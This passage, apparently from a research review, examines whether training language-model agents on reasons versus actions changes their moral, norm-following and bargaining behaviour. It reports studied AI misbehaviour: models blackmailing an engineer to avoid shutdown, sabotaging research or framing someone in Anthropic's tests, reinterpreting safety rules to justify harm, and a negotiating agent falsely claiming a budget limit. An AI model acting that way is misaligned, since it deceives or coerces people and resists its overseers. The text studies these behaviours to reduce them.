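$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the player's payoff from choosing $x$ when the partner chooses $y$, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the Kantian concern, from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperative partner is worth 3 and defecting is worth $4 - 3\kappa$, so the agent should cooperate if $\kappa$ is above 1/3. With a partner who defects, cooperating is worth $3\kappa$ and defecting is worth 1, which gives the same threshold. An agent above it cooperates whatever its partner does.

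Lu and colleagues tested the agents in three games. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. In the trust game, an investor can hand over money that grows, and the other player either returns part of it or keeps it all. The ultimatum game offered only two splits, one equal and one unequal. The original GPT-4o tended to cooperate too much and respond too little to the payoffs. The fine-tuned agents were more self-consistent in all three games, and their choices were closer to the preferences they had learned.

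This is limited evidence that the preferences carry over to the trust and ultimatum games. The training data came from solving standard games of the same kind, so these tests were fairly close to what the agents had seen. The ultimatum game also offered only two splits, so it can't distinguish an agent that wants to offer 30% from one that wants to offer 40%.

A pricing test differed more from the training data. Two sellers repeatedly set prices, and the prompt encouraged either collusion or competition. With the collusive prompt, GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level. The rational agent set lower prices and the moral agent set the lowest, but all three stayed above the competitive level. With the competitive prompt, the rational agent priced at the competitive level and the moral agent priced well below it.

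The moral agent's prices changed least between the two prompts, and GPT-4o's changed most. Fine-tuning on a norm may make an agent less sensitive to its prompt, which should also help it keep following the norm when asked for reasons. But the two prompts did not differ in whether the agents had to give reasons. The training examples contained both reasoning and strategies, so either could have made the moral agent's prices more stable.

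### Two rewards for the same game

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares rewarding actions with rewarding reasons. The models were Google's Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights. Each trained version played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat.

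One version learned from game points alone. Another also received a reward for moral actions, as in the work by Tennant and colleagues:

$$R_A = R_{\text{env}} + \alpha R_{\text{action}}.$$

The third version received a reward for its reasoning, an idea Singh took from *MoralReason*:

$$R_J = R_{\text{env}} + \beta R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the game, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. For $R_{\text{reasoning}}$, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 based on its quality, whether it followed duty-based ethics and whether it supported the action taken. Claude also applied what Singh calls a gamification penalty.

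A single round with the payoffs used earlier shows how the two rewards can differ. Defecting against a cooperative partner earns 4 points, and cooperating earns 3. If the action reward subtracts 3 for that defection (an invented figure), the weight of 0.5 turns this into a loss of 1.5. Defecting is then worth 2.5, so cooperating is better. With the reasoning reward, let $s_C$ be the judge's score for an argument to cooperate and $s_D$ its score for an argument to defect. Cooperating is better only if

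$$3 + 0.5\,s_C > 4 + 0.5\,s_D.$$

The judge would have to score the argument for cooperating more than 2 points higher than the argument for defecting. If it scores a polished argument for defecting just as high, the reward for reasons doesn't discourage defection. The threshold is lower over several rounds, because tit-for-tat punishes defection and game points alone then favour cooperating.

### Results at 27 billion weights

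Singh tested the models on 30 short stories about subjects such as corruption, loyalty and dividing scarce resources. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits. For each story, the model picked one of four actions, each rated from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, including harm, deception and selfishness. Its ethical score is the average rating of the actions it picked, so lower is better. The ratings reflect the judgement of one research group, and nobody measured how much different raters would agree.

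The models also answered 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. Singh repeated both tests with role-play prompts meant to make the models act less ethically. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-27B, with the effect of those prompts averaged over all of them:

| Training | Ethical score, ordinary prompts | Average rise in score under role-play | ETHICS accuracy, ordinary prompts |
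|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.162 | 78.0% |
| Game points only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 77.5% |
| Game points and moral actions | 0.035 | 0.032 | 66.5% |
| Game points and moral reasons | 0.032 | 0.031 | 66.5% |

The two moral rewards had almost the same effect. On ordinary prompts, their scores differed by only 0.003, far too little to rank them with 30 stories, and the untrained model's score already left little room for improvement. Under role-play, both rewards cut the rise in the score by about four fifths.

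Rewarding actions and rewarding reasons also both made the model worse at judging right and wrong. It got 133 of the 200 ETHICS questions right, down from 156, and Singh ruled out unreadable answers as the cause. The model may have become too strict or too lenient, but overall accuracy can't show which. Rewarding reasons didn't protect the model's judgement any better than rewarding actions did. A model can therefore choose slightly better actions in stories while getting worse at identifying which actions are wrong.

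The reasoning reward produced the lowest, and therefore best, ethical scores only in the largest model, although Singh writes that it did so across models. On ordinary prompts, the untrained Gemma-2-9B scored 0.050, better than the versions rewarded for actions (0.072) or reasons (0.067). With Llama, the action reward did slightly better than the reasoning reward (0.065 against 0.072).

### The random reward and the judge

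Any further training could in principle have made the model harder to sway. To check this, Singh trained Gemma-2-27B again with role-play prompts in a quarter of the training episodes. One version received a random reward between 0 and 4, the same range as the judge's scores. There were five training runs for each reward, and the test now had 205 stories:

| Reward | Ethical score, ordinary prompts | Average rise in score under role-play | ETHICS accuracy, ordinary prompts |
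|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.060 | 0.175 | 78.0% |
| Random | 0.062 | 0.168 | 78.1% |
| Moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 67.2% |
| Moral reasons | 0.045 | 0.030 | 67.9% |

The random reward changed almost nothing, so what the judge scored must matter. Accuracy on ETHICS fell only with the moral rewards, so more training by itself probably didn't cause the drop. The reasoning reward protected the model better under role-play this time, but the action reward gave the slightly better score on ordinary prompts.

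It is less clear what the model learned from the judge. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements. The model may have picked up Claude's preferences, or learned to write longer answers that name ethical theories. There was also no control in which the judge scored something with no moral content, such as clarity. If training with that judge also made the model more robust, the moral content of the reasons wouldn't be necessary for the improvement.

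The action reward rarely came into play because Gemma-2-27B already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training. Singh counts only 10 occasions in 3,040 plays of the game. He suggests that rare rewards can still steer training if they consistently point the same way, but he didn't test this against an equally rare reward with no moral meaning.

This high starting rate also limits what the experiment can show about reasons, because the model already tended to cooperate before it was trained to.

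Singh also compared the activations inside each trained model with those of the untrained model, on a scale where 1 means the same. The similarity was 0.83 with the action reward, 0.82 with the reasoning reward and 0.98 with the random reward. The two moral rewards therefore changed the activations by similar amounts, though not necessarily in the same way.

Singh also steered the untrained model towards the reason-trained one, using the difference between their activations at one layer. This reproduced 83% of the average gain in robustness. The untrained model had never practised writing arguments for the judge, so most of the gain apparently doesn't require that practice. The steering may still have changed the arguments the model wrote.

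### Moral language in the smallest model

Singh argues that rewarding reasons works less well in small models because they learn to sound moral without acting morally. At 2 billion weights, role-play raised the ethical score by 0.057 after training on reasons and by 0.037 after training on actions. The difference between these increases shrank to 0.015 at 9 billion weights and disappeared at 27 billion. The judge's scores during training varied more in larger models. At 2 billion weights, their standard deviation was only 0.01, so good and bad behaviour earned almost the same reward.

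The low variation in scores is a good reason to expect the training to fail, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned moral language. If nearly every explanation gets the same score, the reward does little to improve the model's language either. The model may already have sounded moral enough for the judge before training, and learned little beyond the game. Comparing explanations and choices before and after training would better test whether only the explanations changed.

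The source of the figures for the 2-billion-weight model is also unclear. Singh credits them to Tennant and colleagues, but they include a result for a reasoning reward, and An and Du describe Tennant and colleagues' work as rewarding only outputs. Without those figures, the trend with size depends on two Gemma models, and the uncertainty ranges for the two rewards overlap in both. Llama, with 8 billion weights, did better with the reasoning reward under role-play, though that difference is also uncertain.

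### Learning arbitrary norms from other people's reactions

*NormGym* uses norms that, unlike cooperation, have almost no familiar arguments in their favour. A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café, where everyone follows a hidden rule. The rule might be that the queue must zigzag, or that nobody may move on odd-numbered turns. The newcomer has tasks to complete, such as ordering and then leaving. An agent that breaks the rule receives a visible red mark, and the newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule.

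The researchers then tested whether the newcomer could finish its tasks without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so it found the strange rule much easier to follow than to discover.

The models also had to write down what they thought the rule was. Their descriptions of the rules they managed to follow were poor. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful model, but 43% of the separate rules it stated were neither part of the true rule nor implied by it. In one café it correctly described the shape of the queue, but added a compulsory exit route and areas to keep out of. If it had to justify its behaviour, it would cite some rules that don't exist.

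To see whether training helps, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the 50 rules and tested it on the other 17. They compared four training tasks:

| Training task | Accuracy on the task itself, before and after training | Finished without breaking an unseen rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the rule from a list | 16.6%, then 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 26.0%, then 55.7% | 2.0% |
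| Judge whether someone else's move breaks the rule | 53.4%, then 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7%, then 70.2% | 13.7% |

The original model never succeeded in the full test. Each unseen rule had three test episodes, so 13.7% is 7 successes out of 51 and 2.0% is 1 success. Adding judgement to action training seems to have helped, since both versions started from the same weights. But a second training run could easily change numbers this small, and these versions had also trained on successful examples before reinforcement learning.

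Judging someone else's move is closer to giving reasons than choosing an action is, because the model has to apply the rule explicitly. In the action task, the model also wrote its reasoning and its belief about the rule, but the researchers graded the action and gave only a small bonus for stating any belief in the right format. The combined training improved the model's behaviour but barely changed how it revised its beliefs after seeing others break the rule.

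Every version wrote its reasoning before acting, in both training and the test. The experiment therefore shows how the training task affects behaviour under unseen rules only for agents that write out their reasoning.

### Reasoning in agents trained to get a better price

The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* learned to pay as little as possible. When it made a deal, its reward was

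$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|},$$

where $B$ is its budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the agreed price. Paying the whole budget earned 0, and driving the price down to the seller's cost earned 1. The buyer got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the required format. Neither the fairness of the split nor the quality of the buyer's reasons affected the reward.

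Each reply had three parts: a thought hidden from the seller, a message to the seller and a formal action such as an offer. In one test, the buyer had $56 for a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its full budget on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and agreed on $30. Its reward was about 0.79, which is the $26 it saved divided by the $32.76 between its budget and the seller's cost.

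The buyer brought the price down partly by falsely telling the seller that it couldn't go above $30, when its budget allowed $26 more. In its private reasoning, it explained that it was creating a strong pressure point. Since the reward depended on the price, training could favour any reason that lowered it.

The model reached this strategy in stages. It first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers began to walk away. It then made more moderate offers, and later returned to low ones while keeping the seller engaged for longer. It eventually reached a deal in about 90% of the negotiations where one was possible. The researchers attribute this to its growing skill at persuasion, but the messages and the offers changed together, so the results don't show how much the messages contributed.

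The paper also tested untrained buyers with extended reasoning switched on or off:

| Buyer | Average reward with extended reasoning | Average reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.354 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.324 | 0.261 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.234 | 0.286 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.117 | −0.063 |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.007 | −0.218 |

Reasoning helped four of the five, by up to 0.21. Training helped much more, raising the average reward of a related Qwen model from 0.013 to 0.766.

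Even with extended reasoning off, though, the instructions required a private thought in every reply, so the right-hand column doesn't show results for direct answers. The trained buyer also wrote a private thought, and the paper doesn't compare it with a version that gives only its message and its offer.

### Testing trained agents with and without reasons

The missing step is to take agents after this kind of training and vary whether they must give reasons. Singh plans to release the trained models and the 205 stories, so other researchers could run the test without training anything. They would give the same stories to the version trained on actions ($A$) and the version trained on reasons ($J$), once with direct answers ($D$) and once with reasons first ($R$). If $s$ is the average ethical score, the quantity of interest is

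$$(s_{J,R} - s_{J,D}) - (s_{A,R} - s_{A,D}).$$

Lower scores are better, so a negative value would mean that writing reasons helps the reason-trained model more than the action-trained one. That could happen if the reason-trained model had learned to reach moral choices through reasoning. If both kinds of training had taught the choice directly, the value would be close to zero.

A negative value could also arise because the model is unfamiliar with prompts that ask only for a choice, since the judge's reward required it to write its reasoning in training. The choice-first condition would help distinguish the two possible causes because it also asks for an explanation.

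This problem is worse for the negotiating buyer, because training penalised it for leaving out any part of the format. Removing the private thought would therefore test how it handles an unfamiliar instruction as well as how it bargains without reasoning. A better experiment would train one buyer with the private thought and another without it, then test each buyer under both conditions.

The choice of norm also matters. Tennant and colleagues trained selfish agents, then used moral rewards to make them unlearn their strategy. Testing these agents before the unlearning would be more informative than testing a model that cooperated from the start, because if they cooperated when asked for reasons, they would clearly be moving away from their trained norm.

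An arbitrary rule like those in *NormGym* would add a useful comparison. A model can use familiar ideas about fairness to reason from selfish play to cooperation, but those ideas give it no reason to prefer a straight queue to a zigzag. A researcher could train one agent to follow such a rule reliably and another to make selfish offers, then ask both for reasons. If only the selfish agent abandoned its training, ideas about fairness would be the likely cause. If both did, asking for reasons probably weakens trained behaviour in general.

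## Training data that includes reasons, and how models generalise from it

Singh's judge scored reasons that a model had generated itself. A developer can also supply the reasons, either in the examples an agent learns from or in documents it trains on beforehand. An experimenter can then keep the demonstrated choices the same, change the reasons, and test whether the agent behaves differently in situations the examples didn't cover. The experiments so far used coloured objects, cheese and fictional blackmail instead of money, but some of them have controls that the bargaining studies lack.

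An agent can read reasons in its prompt or be trained to write them. An agent trained to write reasons will often do so in a test even if nobody asks, so a better result may only mean that it now reasons before it acts.

### Agents that predicted explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents by reinforcement learning to find the odd one out. The agents weren't language models and knew no language at the start. Each moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for picking the unique one, such as the only green object. The objects matched in pairs in every other respect, so the agent had to compare all four.

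Some agents also had to predict short explanations during training. When an agent faced an object, the explanation named the object's relevant properties. After the agent chose, the explanation named the features that made the choice right or wrong. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time. Agents trained without explanations learned part of the task in a two-dimensional room and did little better than chance in a three-dimensional one.

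Randomly chosen explanations unrelated to the room didn't help, so the extra text to predict wasn't enough by itself. Sentences about the room that ignored what the agent was doing helped less than sentences that responded to it.

The agent's design makes this experiment unusually easy to interpret. Let $m$ be the agent's internal state after it has processed what it has seen. The network has one output for actions, $\pi(a \mid m)$, and a separate one for explanations, $q(e \mid m)$. In outline, training minimises

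$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. Both terms change how the network computes $m$, but the explanation $e$ never goes back into the choice of action. Deleting $q$ after training would leave every action probability the same. So the agents can't have done better by reasoning in words during the test, and the improvement is a pure training effect.

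### Several rules that fit the same examples

In a second experiment, the training examples fit more than one rule. In each, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, and the agent had to choose between them.

Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The rewards were the same in every group. Without explanations, the agents mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to detect. With explanations, they followed the feature they had learned to explain in more than 85% of choices. Picking at random among the three unique objects would match that feature a third of the time. The effect is large,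 though each condition had only three training runs.

The explanations carried information that the rewards didn't, because the researchers chose which feature to mention. This shows that reasons can lead an agent to learn one rule among several that fit the examples, but not that it would learn a better rule from reasons it wrote itself.

Bargaining has the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer trains three agents on identical examples, all of them offers of $30 out of $100 to someone who can refuse, and gives each agent a different reason for the offer. If each agent learns the rule behind its reason, their offers should separate in new games:

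| Reason in the training examples | $100, can refuse | $1,000, can refuse | $100, can't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% is a fair share | $30 | $300 | $30 |
| $30 is enough for a stranger | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| People reject less than 30% | $30 | $300 | $0 |

All three agents would behave the same way in the game they trained on. A developer who wants an agent to learn the first rule may therefore need to include the reason in the training data, or add examples with different stakes and with partners who can't refuse.

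Explanations didn't help when the agents received them as input instead of predicting them. Agents that both received and predicted the explanations did worse than agents that only predicted them. The researchers think these agents could copy the explanation they were given without learning anything about the task.

This result probably doesn't carry over to language models, which can follow a written rule the first time they see it. In *NormGym*, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden rule roughly doubled its success rate. But the earlier result still suggests a risk in training. If the prompt states the reason for an offer in every training example, the model may learn to look for the reason there and have nothing to follow when the prompt omits it.

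### Examples with more ethical deliberation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used reasons in training to reduce what it calls agentic misalignment in its Claude models. In one fictional test, a model working as an email agent learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmail the engineer. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

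The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar temptations, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted. This reduced the rate to 15%, a small improvement for so much closely related training.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most successful instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, operate transparently and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a dataset almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

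The difference between 15% and 3% can't be attributed to reasons alone, because the researchers wrote new responses for the second dataset instead of adding reasons to the first, which already contained some. In one published example from the first dataset, the assistant weighs safety at sea against speed and refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In an example written under the extra instruction, the assistant discusses its ethical obligations at greater length. It also plans to document the problem and object through the proper channels, so the two examples demonstrate different actions as well.

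A stricter test would delete the deliberation from the 3% dataset and train another copy of the model on the remaining actions. If the rate stayed near 3%, the better actions would be responsible for the low rate, whereas a rise towards 15% would mean that the written deliberation was responsible.

These reasons are close to justifications in the sense used so far. Extended thinking was turned off in the transcripts, and Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user sees.

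### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training examples that closely resemble the test can teach a model to pass it without changing much else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations similar to those in the test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such temptations.

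Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one transcript, Claude has no tools to misuse and faces no threat of being shut down. A security architect for a power grid asks it how much capacity automated defences should be able to cut off without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and explains why the decision belongs with the operations team, the company's leadership and perhaps regulators. It then suggests ways to speed up approval.

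This dataset had only 3 million tokens, but it worked as well on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests as 85 million tokens of temptations. The post's introduction says that misalignment fell to zero, but a later comparison implies a rate of about 1%. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour than models trained on the temptations.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. The unrewritten answers also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, so training on that kind of conversation isn't enough by itself to lower the rate much. However, the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for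 it.

A bargaining version of this experiment would be inexpensive to run. A developer could train one copy of a model to advise people on how to divide money, always recommending 30% and explaining why, and train another copy on the same recommendations without the explanations. Both copies would then make offers of their own. If only the first copy offered 30%, the explanations would have caused the model to apply the norm to its own offers as well as its advice.

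The evidence on this method so far comes from Anthropic, which ran these experiments on its own models and has an interest in the method's success. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results.

### The same cheeses, for different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasons before training them on examples. They generated many synthetic texts discussing a model spec, a document that describes how a developer's model should behave. They trained models on these texts after the initial training on general text but before fine-tuning.

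The demonstration used two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. One was first trained on texts that explained certain cheese preferences as a matter of valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other on texts that explained the same preferences as a liking for American culture. Both were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

Li and colleagues tested the models on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effect was weaker in models trained on the texts but not on the cheese conversations. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

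This is very similar to Lampinen and colleagues' second experiment. In both, the demonstrated choices fit more than one rule, and the reasons determine which one the model follows elsewhere. It also fits their finding that predicting explanations works better than receiving them. A language model trains on a document by predicting it token by token, so Llama's weights changed to make the reasons more probable.

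Li and colleagues include Anthropic staff and fellows, but they used other companies' models, which anyone can download. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment.

### Repeating the cheese experiment

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran it on six models. They point out that the texts could work in two ways. Texts that praise American culture might make a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next. The more interesting possibility is that the texts change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. To separate the two, the researchers trained models with and without each ingredient and calculated

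$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{texts}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where $T$ measures how strongly the model shows the value in question.

For example, suppose a model with neither ingredient gives pro-American answers 40% of the time, the cheese conversations alone raise this to 45%, and the texts alone raise it to 55%. If the two effects simply add up, a model with both should reach 60%, and $I$ is zero. Only a higher figure would show that the texts changed what the cheese examples taught. The actual values of $I$ were:

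| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, Gemma's 0.043 is marginal, and the other five could be due to chance. Llama, from the family that Li and colleagues used, had the largest effect for America and none for affordability. So reasons can change what a model learns from identical examples, but these results give no way to predict which reason will work in which model. Baines and colleagues also had to recreate some of the original data and scoring, and trained each version only once.

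### Knowing a rule and following it

Baines and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a setting they designed. Their models acted as clerks who assign crews to trading voyages. One group first trained on texts about clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, for example by giving priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Another group first trained on texts about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Both groups then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter.

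GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, was then tested on cases where the two rules favoured different crews. It followed the charter in 90% of cases when trained on the charter texts, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% when trained on the others. This experiment comes closest to training a norm of fair division, although the model divides work among other people and gives up nothing itself.

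Many of the charter texts showed a clerk applying the rules to a particular case, so they taught by example as well as description. To test description alone, the researchers fine-tuned models on assignments that needed only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models that had trained on the charter texts followed the other two clauses more often than models that hadn't (53% versus 19% for GLM-4.5-Air, and 37% versus 26% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model). The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions.

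In another experiment, models were trained on texts about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and then on examples that used four of the rules. After the second stage, the rate at which the largest model followed the other four rules fell from 74.6% of tests to 49.6%. Similarly, if a bargaining agent's training documents describe a norm that includes offering more to people in need, practising only with partners who are not in need could weaken that part of the norm.

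The effect of the texts also depends on the kind of training that follows them. In a Gemma model with 26 billion weights, the charter texts raised charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised examples, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace. Baines and colleagues report a similar pattern in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where the effects of such texts tended to disappear after models were trained in reasoning.

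Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that texts about Claude's constitution still improved behaviour after reinforcement learning. But their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the texts also encouraged. Baines and colleagues' tasks rewarded an assignment that either rule could have produced. Training for profit or for solving problems may reinforce the values in the texts even less.

A team at Google DeepMind has used the method on Gemini 3 Flash, training it on documents that describe Gemini as having certain traits and then on conversations in which it shows those traits. The team reports that the conversations instilled the traits effectively and that the model still showed them in unfamiliar situations.

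### Explained rules and longer lists of rules

Li and colleagues also tested their method on blackmail and similar temptations. The texts discussed why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The models then trained on short conversations, in some cases with a reasoning trace before each answer. Baines and colleagues later measured the published models again, with similar results:

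| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, measured again | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Conversations with traces | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Texts, then conversations with traces | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

Models trained on the texts and then on conversations without traces also did better than models trained only on conversations with traces. So texts that explain a value can help a model even if its training conversations never show it reasoning from that value.

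More examples can have the same effect, at least in one of the models. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations with traces to as many as 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment with or without the texts. For this model, the texts mainly reduced the number of examples needed. The test may also have become too easy to show any remaining difference.

The researchers then asked whether explanations work better than more rules. They wrote three specs with the same five basic rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split them into many detailed rules. The last two were equally long, and the models trained on the same amount of text for each spec.

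Both longer specs, one with detailed rules and one with explanations, reduced misalignment compared with the basic one. The explanations were better at reducing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with the basic rules to 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

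Policy misuse is a form of motivated reasoning, so this is some evidence that explained rules are harder to argue around. A bargaining agent that has learned only "make fair offers" could decide that 5% is fair because the other player did nothing to earn the money. An agent that has also learned the reason for the rule, for instance that neither player earned the money, would have more trouble making that argument. A rule against offers below 30% would also block the 5% offer, but it wouldn't help with a kind of division that its author hadn't thought of.

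### Tasks where rationales lower accuracy

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how training on reasons affects accuracy in 18 language tasks, from school mathematics to judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B on questions and answers, and another on the same kind of data with a rationale, a few steps of reasoning written by GPT-3.5, between the question and the answer. They kept only rationales that had led GPT-3.5 to the correct answer.

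Accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four mathematics tasks, but it fell on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. Gains were generally larger on tasks where the copy trained without rationales did poorly. Accuracy still fell on some tasks when the researchers tried other models, used different prompts to generate the rationales or had stronger models write them.

The results suggest that, in dividing money, rationales should help most with the arithmetic. But the question of whether to offer 30% at all has no correct answer that a developer could use to filter rationales. Rationales for offering 30% and for offering 50% can both be sound, so the developer would have to choose which to include.

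Rationales also changed how much a model's answers varied. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to every question and measured the model's confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. On the five tasks where rationales most reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, the gap averaged 0.51 without rationales and 0.06 with them. The model trained without rationales was probably repeating the same wrong answer. An agent trained with reasons might likewise vary its offers more when it is unsure how its norm applies, which a mean offer wouldn't show.

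### Learning from reasons or reasoning during the test

Zhu and colleagues' model learned to write rationales in training and also wrote them in the test, while the model trained on answers alone did neither. Like the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, this one therefore combines the effect of training on rationales with the effect of writing them during the test. On the 11 tasks where accuracy fell, training on rationales may have made the model worse at the task, or the model may have learned the task equally well but written rationales during the test that led it away from correct answers.

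Kutasov and colleagues' results have a similar problem. The training examples had no hidden traces, but in a published test transcript, the model trained on advice writes out five options before it acts. It rejects blackmail as a violation of privacy and a betrayal of its principles, and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision. In another transcript, a model without this training also reasons, but it calls blackmail an ethical grey area and recommends it anyway. Training clearly changed the reasons, but it may have changed the choice only through them. In that case, the model might still blackmail the engineer if it had to act without writing anything first.

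In the cheese experiment, both copies of Llama had the same fine-tuning and the same chance to reason in the test, so that chance alone can't explain why one favoured cheap things and the other American ones. The texts must have caused the difference, though possibly by changing what each model wrote before it answered.

This explanation is less likely for the clerks. Their training examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens long, and the assistant's response took up about 2% of that, or roughly 6 to 24 tokens, which is enough to name the crews but hardly enough to give reasons for choosing them. If the models kept to this format in the test, they followed the charter or the price without writing out any reasons. Together with Lampinen and colleagues' agents, whose explanations couldn't affect their choices, the clerks are the best evidence that reasons in training can change how an agent acts when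 nobody asks it to explain.

A company that always lets its agent reason before acting may not care which explanation is right. But the difference matters to a user who asks only for a number, because a norm that works only through written reasons would fail when the agent writes none.

Researchers could check this by running Li and colleagues' published models through the same temptations twice, once with the usual reasoning and once with an instruction to act immediately. If Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misbehaviour stayed near 5% without reasoning, the training texts and conversations would have changed its choices directly. If the rate rose back towards 68%, its good behaviour would depend on what it writes first. Qwen2.5-32B was trained with reasoning traces, so the instruction to act immediately would be unfamiliar to it. Researchers would also need to test a version trained without traces,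 to show how much of any change comes from that unfamiliarity.

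## What happens when the reasons asked for conflict with the trained behaviour

The charter texts and Claude's constitution gave models reasons that supported the behaviour they were learning, but a demand for reasons can also conflict with training. Suppose a developer has trained an agent to offer 30, and a client tells it to justify every offer on the principle that both players have an equal claim to the money. The agent might start offering 50. It might keep offering 30 and reinterpret the principle to fit, writing that an equal claim means an equal chance to bargain. Or it might offer 30 and admit that this breaks the principle.

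The principle is also an instruction, so it could change the offer even if the agent wrote no reasons. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs four conditions. Let $P$ mean that the prompt states the principle and $N$ that it doesn't, and let $R$ and $D$ stand for reasons-first and direct answers as before. The extra effect of reasoning under the principle is

$$(m_{P,R} - m_{P,D}) - (m_{N,R} - m_{N,D}).$$

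In an invented example, the mean offers without the principle are 30 when the agent answers directly and 33 when it gives reasons first. With the principle, they are 42 and 50. Asking for reasons first therefore raises offers by 3 points without the principle and by 8 with it, so the extra effect is 5 points. An experimenter who compared only the 30 with the 50 might credit the reasons with all 20 points, although stating the principle alone raised the direct offers by 12.

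### Training on selfish rules of thumb

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, fine-tuned three models of 9 to 12 billion parameters on short rules about fairness and cheating. The rules came from a public dataset about everyday situations that people had described on Reddit. One copy of each model learned from the original rules and from actions that followed them. Another copy learned from opposite rules and actions written by GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to justify the behaviour as self-protection or reputation management. The second copy therefore learned selfish reasons along with selfish behaviour.

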